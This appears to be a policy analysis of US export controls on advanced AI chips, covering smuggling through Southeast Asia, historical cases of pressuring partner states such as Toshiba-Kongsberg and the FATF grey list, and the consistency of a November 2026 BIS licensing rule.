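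Nvidia told the Times that it takes smuggling allegations seriously and is cooperating with the American investigation of Megaspeed. It also announced that it would hire a chief compliance officer and a vice-president for national security. Daniel Newman, who runs the technology analysis firm Futurum Group, defended Nvidia's earlier conduct, saying that "checking the box was sufficient" across the industry and that regulators should say exactly what they want. He has a point, since American rules on chips changed several times in those years, but that doesn't explain why chips kept reaching a company that Nvidia had decided to block.

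BIS has now given sellers somewhat clearer instructions. According to A&O Shearman, if a foreign data centre will not disclose enough about its customers, the seller must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. Sellers must also tell buyers that later changes in how they use the chips may require American permission.

Relying first on the seller has limits, because a company that profits from a sale is a poor judge of whether to make it. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, asked Commerce Department investigators for information about the Megaspeed inquiry, according to NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*. They refused to meet him, and no reporting so far establishes that Nvidia got favourable treatment. Nvidia also has no power to search a warehouse in Penang. It makes sense to hold sellers responsible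 for whom they supply and for sharing their records, and the partner state responsible for what only its police and customs officers can do.

### Partners too valuable to cut off

A bargain deters a partner only if the partner believes Washington would cut off its chips. In 2004 the United States needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda and did not punish the Pakistani state. The reasons BIS gave for favouring the Emirates, such as military cooperation and investment, would also be reasons to be lenient if chips went missing there. Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and the other approved American companies would lobby against any penalty that delayed their Emirati data centres.

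If BIS approves companies one by one, it could suspend G42 without breaking with the Emirates. Smaller penalties are also more credible. A government may doubt that Washington would ever cut it off entirely, but it could well expect a 90-day pause in new approvals for a company that had failed an audit.

Washington's own record is another reason for doubt. A former Commerce Department employee told CBS News that enforcement officers had found suspicious activity at Southeast Asian sites that had received Nvidia chips, and that the department's leaders did nothing. If that is true, the United States already had some of the evidence that inspections are supposed to produce and did not use it.

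The other main objection is that smugglers are not bound by an agreement their government signs. Malaysia can promise that no chips will leave without a permit, but a trader willing to forge papers will ignore that promise. If the agreement treated every diverted chip as a breach, a government that worked hard to enforce it could lose its chip supply over a crime it had no way to prevent.

The agreement could instead define breach by what the government does. The government might have to open an inquiry within 30 days of a credible warning, admit American inspectors and share its customs records. If it did all this, it would not be in breach even if it still lost some chips to smugglers. The United States would have to accept that it could not punish the state for every diversion, though BIS could still reduce shipments, on grounds of risk, to a country with large losses.

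Partner governments would also want to know whether Washington would keep its side of the deal. BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule's offer four months after making it, so a government that had spent that time negotiating assurances would have received nothing in return.

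## Whether pressure on partner states has improved their controls

Washington and Brussels have pressed friendly or neutral governments over private traders' sales several times since the 1980s. "Improvement" could mean stricter laws, more frequent enforcement, or fewer goods reaching forbidden buyers. There is plenty of evidence about laws, some about enforcement, and very little about whether fewer goods got through.

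### Toshiba and Kongsberg

During the Cold War the United States and its allies used Cocom, a committee in Paris and the forerunner of the Wassenaar Arrangement, to agree on which goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. Cocom had 16 members and no binding treaty, so each government enforced the lists under its own law. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four machines for cutting ship propellers, worth $17.4 million. The machines could control nine axes of movement at once, and Cocom barred those with three or more. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), the company told the Japanese government that it was selling a simpler model to improve an electric utility in Leningrad. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computers that guided the machines. American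 officials believed that the sale made Soviet submarines quieter. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion.

Japan took action over the sale only after American pressure, although there had been an earlier tip. An employee of a trading firm involved in the sale reportedly wrote to Cocom in December 1985, after failing to get paid for his silence. Japan's trade ministry asked the company and accepted its denial, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc*. The ministry reopened the matter in April 1987 at American urging, according to a chronology in the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987). Police raided 14 offices and homes on 30 April. On 15 May the government banned Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year,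 which cost the company an estimated $100 million or more.

Congress wanted to go further. By mid-July the Senate had voted to ban all Toshiba goods from the United States for two to five years, and Japan's trade minister, Hajime Tamura, had flown to Washington to apologise and promise reforms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Sale ‘Criminal,’ Japanese Says* (1987). Other bills would have restricted American technology and military aid for any Cocom member whose controls Washington judged inadequate.

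The Reagan administration opposed these bills, although it too blamed governments. A White House statement published by the Reagan Library (1987) said that the real problem lay in national control systems, which allied governments were responsible for fixing. The State Department argued in its papers that allies would have less reason to cooperate if cooperation led to costly sanctions. The same objection applies to penalising partners over chips. The department also wanted to "keep precise standards vague and discretion maximal", because a published standard would show exporters how to stay just inside it. BIS's warning about countries that "tolerate" evasion has the same advantage because it leaves the term undefined.

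Japan passed its new law on 4 September 1987, about five months after the inquiry reopened. The law raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five and the maximum export ban from one year to three, and it made attempted diversion a crime. It also resolved doubts about the ministry's authority to enforce Cocom's lists. A Tokyo court had raised those doubts in 1969 by ruling that the ministry could restrict exports only for economic reasons. Nomos Corporation, a Washington firm that reviewed the system about three years after the scandal, found that the ministry's export-control staff had grown from 40 to 103. It counted at least five criminal cases since Toshiba's, compared with at most three in the previous 35 years.

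Prosecutions rose from about one a decade to five in three years, which is the best evidence in any of the cases considered here that enforcement improved along with the law. More prosecutions could mean more smuggling, but a jump that large looks like a change in policing. Nearly 2,200 companies had also set up internal compliance programmes.

The effect on trade is less clear. By March 1988 Japanese exports to the Soviet Union had fallen by about 20 per cent, and a trade association official told the Monitor there had been hardly any machinery exports in the second half of 1987. He said many manufacturers "got scared after seeing what happened to Toshiba", which suggests that the punishment of one firm, and the publicity, caused much of the fall. An Eastern European trade official thought Japanese companies were overreacting. The figures also include lawful trade, and nobody measured the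 illegal trade.

The American penalties took effect on 28 December 1988, almost 16 months after Japan passed its law, so they can't have caused it, but the threat of them may have. Under the National Archives' *Executive Order 12661* (1988), federal agencies could not buy from the Toshiba or Kongsberg groups for three years, and Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary could not sell to the United States at all. A Tokyo court had already fined Toshiba Machine $15,000 and given two executives suspended sentences. When congressional negotiators agreed on further penalties, Japan's government called them "deplorable" and argued that they would set back its own efforts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*. The penalties did not visibly damage cooperation afterwards. By the time of Nomos's review, Japanese and American officials had met three times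 to coordinate export policy, and Japan had sent licence examiners to train in Washington.

Norway's prosecutor general ordered a police inquiry on 27 February 1987, two months before the affair became public, although American officials had probably been pressing in private. In June, after a senior White House official had visited Oslo, the government announced a new law with a ten-year limit for bringing charges. The old two-year limit had just expired for most of the suspects. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, reported that Norway also closed Kongsberg's trading company and planned to increase its licensing staff by about half.

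Norwegian police also found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years. All of their governments except West Germany's ignored Norwegian requests for help, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Congress had aimed its anger mainly at Japan and Norway, so the other four countries are the nearest thing in the record to a comparison group, and their response suggests that pressure helped. The comparison is rough, though, because Japan had also not yet let Norwegian police interview several Japanese suspects.

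Japan also had unusually strong reasons to give way. The United States accounted for about 38 per cent of its trade and the Soviet Union for 1.3 per cent. Malaysia has much weaker reasons, because its data centres have many Chinese customers. Washington was asking Japan to enforce a list that Japan had helped to write. Japan did not yield on the point closest to the chip dispute. It still claimed no authority over goods once they had left the country, and Nomos thought Japan unlikely ever to adopt American-style re-export controls.

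### The empty list of countries

In 2007 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) threatened countries directly. On 26 February it proposed a list of "Destinations of Diversion Concern", which would fill Country Group C, an empty slot in its table of countries. Export Law Blog reported that the criteria included the volume of goods passing through a country and the weakness of its export controls. Exporters could expect stricter licensing for any destination on the list. Days later BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2007) added two entities in the United Arab Emirates.

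On 12 March the Emirati economy minister, Sheikha Lubna, said the Emirates was approving an export-control law written with the US Commerce Department. She was "very confident" that the law would keep the country out of Group C, according to Inside Trade's *UAE Develops Export Control Law In Joint Effort With U.S* (2007). Her statement is valuable evidence because governments rarely connect a reform to a foreign threat so openly. But an export-control law takes more than two weeks to draft, so the work must have started before BIS published its proposal. The threat may have sped up the law. The Emirates also had other reasons to adopt it, since Dubai had been the hub of the Khan network, Resolution 1540 required such a law, and the government wanted foreign suppliers for a nuclear power programme.

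Morgan Lewis' *Overview of the UAE's Export Control Regime* (2020) identifies Federal Law 13 of 2007 as the result of pressure on the UAE. Enforcing the law was harder than passing it. In September 2007, Emirati officials told an American delegation that export control was a new field for them and would be more difficult because the UAE was a trading country rather than a manufacturer, according to *Successful US-UAE Legal/Regulatory Workshop*, a leaked American cable published by Scoop.

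Eighteen years later the Emirates were still a common route for evading American sanctions. Between February and July 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned dozens of companies, people and ships based there, according to Chambers' *Amid shifting geopolitical priorities*. Much of the conduct broke American financial sanctions rather than Emirati export law, so it does not prove that the 2007 law failed. When BIS promoted the Emirates in July 2026, it argued that close work with the local authorities had reduced the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*. BIS had a political interest in that conclusion, and no published count of diverted goods supports it.

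BIS never put a country in Group C. Congress then wrote its own version into the Iran sanctions act of 1 July 2010, which required the president to designate any country whose government allowed substantial diversion of sensitive goods to Iran. Under the U.S. Code, he had to report the designation to Congress and then, within 45 days, require licences for the goods concerned. He could delay the licence requirement for 12 months if the government was taking steps to improve its controls, and he could also waive it. The designation would end once he certified that the country had "adequately strengthened" its export controls.

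The act gave a government both a test and a way off the list, which BIS's November 2026 rule does not. But no president appears ever to have designated a country, so nobody knows whether the chance to get off the list would have encouraged reform. Supporters could argue that the threat alone was enough, but presidents may also have thought that naming a friendly country would do too much harm. The Battle Act of 1951 makes the second explanation at least plausible. It denied American aid to any country that let strategic goods go to the communist bloc, and presidents repeatedly made exceptions for allies.

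### Malaysia and Pakistan

Malaysia changed its law without a public threat aimed specifically at it, but the change took seven years from the exposure of the Khan network. According to MITI, Malaysia's trade ministry, the cabinet decided on 5 October 2005 that existing controls were insufficient and that Resolution 1540 required the country to write a comprehensive law. The lower house passed the Strategic Trade Act on 5 April 2010 and the upper house passed it on 6 May. The act came into force on 1 April 2011, according to MASSA's *The Strategic Trade Act (STA) 2010*.

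The first vote came a week before Malaysia's prime minister attended President Obama's Nuclear Security Summit in Washington. Lieggi and Sabatini noted in *Malaysia's Export Control Law* that the government announced on the eve of the summit that it had enacted the law, although by the ministry's own dates the upper house had yet to vote. The Institute for Science and International Security, in *Malaysia finally adopts national export controls*, thought the act would spare Malaysia embarrassment at the summit. The government denied any connection between the law and the summit, according to Arms Control Wonk (2010), a blog on nuclear policy. Both could be partly right, since a UN duty seems to have started the work in 2005, and an approaching summit is a common reason for a parliament to finish a long-delayed bill.

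The National Nuclear Security Administration (2021), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation, later called Malaysia a regional champion of strategic trade controls. The praise came in an anniversary statement, not an audit, and diversion of chips through Malaysia became public in 2025. Still, that year's chip permits are based on the act.

Washington did not penalise Pakistan in 2004 and increased its aid. In September of that year, seven months after Khan's confession, Pakistan nevertheless passed a law that punished unauthorised nuclear exports with up to 14 years in prison. American diplomats had probably pressed Pakistan in private, and the Security Council had just adopted Resolution 1540. The case is evidence that a government may legislate quickly without being penalised, but not that it will prosecute the people responsible for past exports.

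### The export ban on Kyrgyzstan

The European Union has gone further than the United States did with Group C. In June 2023 it gave itself the power to stop exports of particular goods to a third country that was being used to evade its sanctions on Russia. It called this a last resort, for use after persuasion had failed. It first used the power on 23 April 2026, when it banned exports of certain metalworking machines and communications equipment to Kyrgyzstan. The customs codes listed in Interfax's *EU activates anti-circumvention tool for first time* (2026) cover computer-controlled machining centres and a broad class of devices that includes routers.

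The EU relied on trade statistics and did not have to prove that any Kyrgyz official intended to help Russia. A draft described in RFE/RL's *Kyrgyzstan May Be First State Targeted Under EU Anti‑Circumvention Rules* put European exports of these items to Kyrgyzstan in the first ten months of 2025 at nearly 800 per cent above their level before the invasion of Ukraine. Kyrgyz exports of the same goods to Russia had risen by about 1,200 per cent. Re-export is by far the most likely explanation when both flows grow roughly tenfold together, though both may have started from a low base. Kinstellar, a law firm, pointed out that the same approach could be applied to other countries. The method would work poorly for chips that companies bill through Singapore or rent out.

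The EU's threat of an export ban had been public for almost three years when the EU concluded that, despite repeated talks, the Kyrgyz authorities had not introduced effective controls. The law firm Ashurst reported that the EU had found a systematic and persistent risk of re-export to Russia. Part of the reason is probably economic, since re-exporting was profitable and Kyrgyzstan's customs union with Russia means that traders face few checks at that border. It was also uncertain whether the EU would impose the ban, because all 27 member states had to agree. RFE/RL's diplomatic sources expected that Germany, a large supplier of machinery, might object.

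Kyrgyz officials responded once the ban was close. Daniyar Amangeldiev, a senior member of the cabinet, had worried about "consequences for our image", according to the Atlantic Council's *EU targets Kyrgyzstan as Brussels seeks to prevent Russian sanctions evasion*. He told a news site that the authorities were ready to act against companies supplying sanctioned goods to Russia (The Insider's *EU bans sale of CNC machines to Kyrgyzstan*). In June the EU held a day of training in Bishkek for Kyrgyz companies, banks and logistics operators (Bland 2026, *EU Sanctions Seminar in Bishkek Puts Kyrgyzstan’s Russia Trade Under Scrutiny*). These are small results, though seven months is a short time.

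No trade figures yet show what the ban did. It should reduce direct European sales of the two products it covers, whatever the Kyrgyz government does, but traders may send them through another country instead.

The EU also kept penalising firms. It restricted 60 entities in the same package (Baker McKenzie, *EU implements 20th sanctions package against Russia*). In July it took measures against three more Kyrgyz companies, a Kyrgyz bank and two companies in Kazakhstan (Ismailov, *EU Sanctions Kazakhstan Kyrgyzstan Firms in Latest Russia Package*, 2026), and in October it announced measures against 12 more people and entities (Council of the EU, *Closing loopholes*, 2026). Kazakhstan, where the EU has so far listed only firms, may become a useful comparison with Kyrgyzstan once 2026 trade data for both countries are available.

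### Fishing warnings and the money-laundering list

Two international rating systems have pressured states over private conduct far more often than export controls have. Under the first, the EU has been able since 2010 to give a formal warning, or yellow card, to a government that fails to police illegal fishing by its boats or in its waters. If the government does not improve, the EU can issue a red card and ban the country's seafood.

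The EU gave Thailand a yellow card on 21 April 2015, when Thailand was selling it hundreds of millions of euros' worth of seafood a year. By November Thailand had replaced its 1947 fisheries law. It then required satellite tracking on larger boats and set up inspection centres in its ports, and the EU withdrew the warning on 8 January 2019. Thailand was under other pressure too. The United States had put it in the worst category of its human-trafficking report in 2014, and in 2015 Associated Press reporters exposed slavery in the seafood trade. Thailand also had a military government that could make law by decree, which partly explains how quickly it acted. After the warning ended, the fishing industry lobbied to loosen the rules, much as American officials had feared that Japanese companies would relax once the pressure on them stopped.

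A red card, the EU's ban on a country's fish, does not always lead to reform. Cambodia, Belize and Guinea all received one on the same day in 2014. Belize and Guinea reformed enough to have theirs lifted, in 2014 and 2016 respectively, but Cambodia's was still in place more than a decade later. Cambodia sold little fish to Europe, so it lost little by ignoring the ban.

The second system is the grey list of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Inspectors examine how well a country enforces the standards. If it does badly, the FATF puts it on the list with an agreed set of fixes, and removes it when inspectors confirm that it has made them. Listing hurts a country because foreign banks tend to check its customers more closely, though the FATF itself issues no fines.

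The FATF listed the United Arab Emirates on 4 March 2022 and removed it on 23 February 2024. The Emirates had to increase money-laundering investigations and prosecutions, ask foreign governments for help more often, and look harder for evasion of UN sanctions. It had already created a national office for this work and a specialised court in Dubai in 2021, after a critical FATF report in 2020. As in Japan, much of the reform was made under threat of listing rather than after it. Foreign direct investment in the Emirates rose during the listing, so lost investment is unlikely to be the main reason it completed the reforms. The government promotes the country as a financial centre and may simply have disliked being on the list.

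Unlike the export-control cases, grey-listing has happened often enough for researchers to estimate its effects. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that listing reduced a country's capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries were more likely than others to bring their laws against terrorist financing up to the FATF's standard. In both studies, the effect of listing is hard to isolate because countries are listed when they already have problems. Neither study measured whether flows of illicit money fell.

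Pakistan was on the Financial Action Task Force's grey list from June 2018 to October 2022. In that period its courts convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of financing terrorism, after the state had been reluctant for years to act against him. Unlike the sanctions of the 1990s, the grey listing came with a written set of tasks that Pakistan could complete to be removed, and the government completed them. The comparison is imperfect because Pakistan was also seeking loans in 2020, but it supports the view that the design of a penalty matters as much as its size.

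### Threats, penalties and measures against firms

| Country | What the state faced | Change in its controls | Evidence about the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1987 | Threats in Congress against its companies and against Cocom members | New law in about five months; staff and prosecutions rose | Machinery exports to the Soviet bloc fell sharply; no figures for illegal sales |
| Norway, 1987 | American demands and threats against a state-owned company | New law announced within four months of the police inquiry | None |
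| UAE, 2007 | Threat of a place in Group C | New law the same year | No measure of diversion; many later sanctions cases |
| Thailand, 2015–2019 | Threat of a seafood ban | New law in seven months; better tracking of boats | No reliable count of illegal catch |
| Kyrgyzstan, 2023–2026 | Threat for almost three years, then a ban on two products | No effective controls before the ban, according to the EU | No figures since the ban |
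| UAE, 2022–2024 | Grey-listing | Completed the agreed tasks in two years | No measure of laundering |
| Pakistan, 2004 | No state-level penalty | New law in seven months | No known repeat of the Khan sales |
| Malaysia, 2004–2011 | No public threat aimed at it | New law in force after seven years | Later smuggling cases, including chips |

Four of the five governments that first faced a threat (Japan, Norway, the Emirates in 2007 and Thailand) tightened their laws within a year. This is weak evidence that the threats worked, because some of them might have done so anyway. If an embarrassed government had an even chance of tightening its law without any threat, four or more out of five would still do so about 19 per cent of the time. If the chance were 80 per cent, the figure would be about 74 per cent. Pakistan and Malaysia both legislated without a state-level penalty, so an 80 per cent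 chance is plausible. The cases also weren't drawn at random. People remember Toshiba because it was a scandal, and a scandal pushes a government to reform even without a threat.

How quickly a state reformed is somewhat better evidence that threats work than the fact that it reformed. The four governments that responded to threats acted within months, while Malaysia, which had a general UN duty and no deadline, took years. Pakistan passed its law quickly, which counts against this pattern, although the country was probably under heavy private pressure.

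There is much less evidence about penalties already in force. The ban on Kyrgyzstan is too recent to judge, the American penalties on Toshiba came after Japan had reformed, and the law on diversion to Iran was apparently never used against a country. Only the rating systems provide repeated examples of penalised states, and the results vary with what the government had to lose. Cambodia put up with its ban, while the Emirates and Pakistan made the changes needed to get off the grey list, each with a written account of what it had to do.

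The November 2026 chip rule is an unfamiliar kind of test because BIS imposed the licence requirement at once, giving Malaysia and Singapore no chance to avoid it by reforming. The rule could produce better evidence than any of the older cases if BIS published the share of its end-use checks that found chips missing before and after November 2026, both in the five listed countries and in neighbouring countries left off the list. BIS already carries out these checks, but buyers could hide missing chips by filling warehouses with dummy servers.

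## Whether similar conduct brings similar penalties

The Financial Action Task Force judges every country it inspects against the same written standards. The November 2026 rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security names five countries but publishes no common standard, so a government on the list can reasonably ask why other countries are not on it. What that government concludes matters to Washington, which depends on its police.

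One way to test the American reasons is to write each as a neutral rule, which names no country and treats countries in the same position alike. A licence requirement for every country where inspectors find more than a set share of chips missing would pass this test. A requirement that covers Singapore but not Taiwan needs a stated difference between them.

### Countries on and off the list

| Place | American licence for advanced chips | Its own controls on re-export | Action against alleged smugglers |
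|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Since November 2026, except for American-owned buyers | Strategic-goods law that omits Washington's AI chip thresholds | Fraud and money-laundering charges |
| Malaysia | Same as Singapore | Permit required since July 2025 | Seizures and a police inquiry |
| Thailand | Same as Singapore | Framework not fully in force | None reported |
| Indonesia | Same as Singapore | No dedicated law | Raid on Megaspeed's office at the FBI's request |
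| Taiwan | None | Plans to align with American controls | Nine people indicted (eight by one count) |
| United Arab Emirates | Since November 2023; approved buyers exempt since July 2026 | Export-control law since 2007 | None reported |

BIS treats the four Southeast Asian countries alike although their laws differ a good deal. Maria Monica Wihardja, a fellow at the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, pointed out in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that Indonesia relies on scattered customs and trade laws, so a trader there may be able to re-export goods without clear legal consequences. That is a sound reason to require licences for Indonesia, and a neutral rule could state it, but it does not explain why Singapore faces the same requirement.

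Taiwan is the closest match for Singapore. Both have charged alleged smugglers under ordinary local laws, with Taiwan using offences such as forgery and breach of trust. According to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*, prosecutors call an Nvidia manager surnamed Chang the "core figure" in the scheme, and Taiwan's coast guard seized 56 of the servers in May 2026. Nvidia says it found no sign that he knew of any diversion, and it told political officials that he should not be under investigation. The officials replied that they had no role in the case. Taiwan therefore has a good record of prosecuting, as does Singapore.

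The amounts are a better reason for the difference. If Taiwan's 130 servers were worth about $400,000 each, like those seized in Malaysia, they would total about $52 million, compared with more than $390 million in Singapore's original case. Taiwan also plans to align its controls with Washington's, which Singapore has not promised to do. A neutral rule could use either the value involved or the alignment of controls as a test. BIS has not said that it used either, and it may have had a more practical motive. Taiwan makes most of Nvidia's processors, and licences could slow a trade on which American companies depend.

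Ryan Fedasiuk told Hindustan Times that Washington might later want to look at other markets the rule had missed. That is a fair defence of the list's omissions, but it doesn't justify including Brazil, since none of the American, Singaporean or Taiwanese prosecutions described earlier involves that country.

Inspection results could settle some of this. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, gave BIS until 1 December to provide the results of all its end-use checks on AI chips and servers in Asia, including any that the Commerce Department had cancelled, according to RedState's *House Foreign Affairs Is Pulling on a Thread* (2026). If the checks found chips missing far more often in Malaysia than in Taiwan, BIS could defend the list as based on risk.

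### The Emirates and the countries under licence

The Emirates had stricter terms than Singapore until November 2026. Both countries are now formally under a licence requirement with exemptions, but the exemptions differ. Emirati government agencies and two Emirati AI companies can buy chips without a licence, while Singaporean ministries and Singaporean companies with clean records still need one.

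BIS credited the Emirates with commitment to export controls and close work with American officials. A neutral rule could reward both, but Singapore would also have a claim to credit under it. The Commerce and Justice Departments issued a statement on Megaspeed on 16 November 2026, the day BIS announced the new licence requirement. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that, according to the statement, BIS agents inspected the company in June 2025 "working with Singapore law enforcement officials".

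BIS also cited Emirati military help and investment in the United States. Neither is much evidence that a server will stay in Abu Dhabi, though both may be good reasons for friendship. Washington applied these reasons inconsistently. American warships and aircraft have used bases in Singapore under an agreement dating from 1990, and Thailand and Brazil are major non-NATO allies. Washington gave Pakistan the same status in 2004, months after Khan's confession, a decision that no neutral rule about proliferation could have justified.

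Ties to China do not clearly distinguish the countries either. In December 2025 Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that BIS had just approved about $1 billion in chips for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia despite their close relations with China, according to Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*. Singapore and Malaysia also try to stay on good terms with both the United States and China. If that makes them riskier, it should make the Emirates riskier too.

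### American owners and American sellers

American-owned data centres in the five listed countries do not need the new licence, largely because the US government can punish their parent companies. A rule could apply the same reasoning without mentioning nationality by exempting any buyer that puts money within reach of American courts.

The Malaysian company in Johor that wants 100 servers costing $28 million could provide a bank guarantee of $56 million, because BIS can fine an exporter up to twice the value of a transaction. If a bank charged 2 per cent a year, the guarantee would cost about $1.1 million, much less than the $3.5 million in sales that the company might lose during a three-month wait for a licence. A small company might not get such a guarantee, but it would at least have the option of seeking one. BIS did something similar in 2018, when it made the Chinese telecoms company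 ZTE put $400 million in escrow, to be forfeited if ZTE broke the rules again.

Most of the known smuggling routes also began with American companies or residents. Greg Lui ran his business near Los Angeles, and Janford Realtor was a Florida company. Their suppliers needed no export licence for sales inside the United States, because the goods had not yet left the country. A neutral response to smuggling through shell companies would require sellers to report large orders from unfamiliar buyers in Florida as well as in Malaysia. BIS's export powers may not cover sales within the country, in which case Congress would have to act.

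Super Micro is the American company to compare with a partner state. Prosecutors have charged its co-founder and a manager in its Taiwan office, but not the company. Singapore has also been investigating Super Micro, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*, and the two disagree about how much the company cooperated. American prosecutors can charge a company for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work. A reasonable ground for not charging Super Micro is that the defendants allegedly used dummy servers to deceive its own auditors. But a government whose customs officers were deceived in the same way could ask for the same treatment, and the five-country rule makes no allowance for that.

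### Chips that Washington approved for China

On 19 November 2026, the day the licence requirement took effect, Mast used the Export Control Reform Act to publish normally confidential records of applications to sell Nvidia and AMD chips to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). BIS approved 879,868 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Companies had asked to send 3.4 million.

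The approvals covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. Even if every chip were an H200, the total would be more than 17 times the three-year allowance that the Diffusion Rule would have given an ordinary partner such as Malaysia. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, a Reuters report, lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies account for about 31 per cent of the approved chips, and the Pentagon now names all of them as linked to the Chinese military.

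The timing makes this somewhat less damning. Only Tencent was on the Pentagon's list when BIS approved the sales, and the other three joined it in June 2026, according to RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026). The list is separate from the Entity List and does not itself ban exports. RedState also reported the committee's finding that every Nvidia and AMD application described the risk of diversion as "low", but the sellers made that assessment themselves and stood to profit from approval.

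Few of these chips seem to have reached China, so the approvals are better evidence of what Washington would allow than of what Chinese companies received. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia has since said that it stopped shipping H200s to China.

In its defence, the government argues that a licensed sale differs from smuggling. When BIS moved these chips to case-by-case review in January 2026, it described them as commercially available and said the change would protect American leadership in AI. The most advanced chips stayed under stricter rules. A defender of the policy quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026) noted that the rule excluded military end users and contained controls on remote access. Licensing, unlike smuggling,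 lets BIS choose the buyer, the quantity and the type of chip. A neutral rule could therefore allow advanced chips into China only with American approval, and a Malaysian trader who shipped them without it would still break that rule.

The approvals weaken the claim that the chips are too dangerous for China to have at all. Meeks noted that the Justice Department had recently called H200s "integral to modern military applications". A month after the department announced the case against Alan Hao Hsu's smuggling network, which dealt in H100s and H200s, BIS was ready to consider open sales of H200s to China. The American government would also take a 25 per cent fee on the sales, which gives it a reason to approve them that is unrelated to security.

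As a result, the listed partners now face rules awkwardly similar to those for China. BIS decides case by case whether to allow H200 exports to Tencent or to a Malaysian university. The Chinese buyer must meet extra conditions, and the Malaysian one can also apply for newer chips under the same standard. Still, Malaysia has lost free access and now faces the kind of review that BIS introduced for China as a concession.

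Forkast, citing Reuters, reported in July 2026 that BIS had cleared ZTE Kangxun Telecom to buy H200s. Its parent, ZTE, pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally sending American equipment to Iran, and BIS named ZTE Kangxun in its 2018 export ban on the group. A past offender in China can therefore get a licence while a Malaysian company that has never broken a rule waits for one. BIS may have had good reasons, but it has not published them.

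This contrast predates the Trump administration's H200 policy. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*, the Commerce Department approved 301 licences worth almost $103 billion for Huawei and SMIC, both restricted Chinese companies, between November 2020 and April 2021. BIS replied that an "arbitrary snapshot in time" could misrepresent its decisions. In CNA's *Biden official grilled over $23 billion in tech licenses* (2023), Meeks made a similar point about $23 billion in licences for blacklisted firms, because the totals gave no information about the transactions. That objection is weaker now because the 2026 records name buyers and chips.

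### Chinese firms that Commerce did not list

In June 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had held back more than 100 companies from the Entity List, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT (The Straits Times, *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*, 2026). According to Reuters, the interagency committee had approved the listings in 2025, but Commerce never published the decisions. Anonymous sources said that Kessler had avoided listing Chinese parties since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly answer Reuters' questions about the missing additions, but said it used many enforcement tools every day.

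The Reuters report suggests another explanation for the delay over Megaspeed. The committee may have voted to list the company long before November 2026 and then waited for Commerce to publish the listing, though Reuters did not say that Megaspeed was among the firms whose listings were held back.

DeepSeek is the clearest example of uneven penalties. A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that the company had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get restricted chips. If so, Washington has imposed a licence requirement on the countries where the shells operated but left DeepSeek off its blacklist. Another source told Reuters that the government had also identified dozens of Chinese companies selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities and had not listed them. When BIS resumed listing companies on 23 November, all seven it added were in Southeast Asia,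 although Alibaba owned one of them.

President Trump gave a reason of this kind himself, saying that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had been trying to avoid damaging relations with China, according to Anews. A government can have good reasons to avoid a trade fight, especially with a country that controls much of the supply of rare earth minerals. But as a general rule, this would mean that Washington goes easier on governments that can retaliate. Malaysia could not benefit from such a rule, and every partner would have a reason to acquire some means of retaliation.

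Asked about a report that the US was holding off blacklisting DeepSeek, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian accused Washington of abusing export controls such as the Entity List and urged it to stop politicising trade and technology, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). But experts cited by the newspaper called holding off "a positive signal" for relations.

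### Whether uneven treatment weakens cooperation

The evidence so far does not show that partners have decided that stopping H100s at the airport brings them no benefit, though they might conclude that from all this. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that, shortly before BIS announced its rule, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Singapore and Malaysia both offered more help after the announcement. Wihardja called the restrictions "a good wake-up call", and the experts CNA interviewed thought the restrictions could push Indonesia to pass an export-control law and Thailand to carry out its existing framework.

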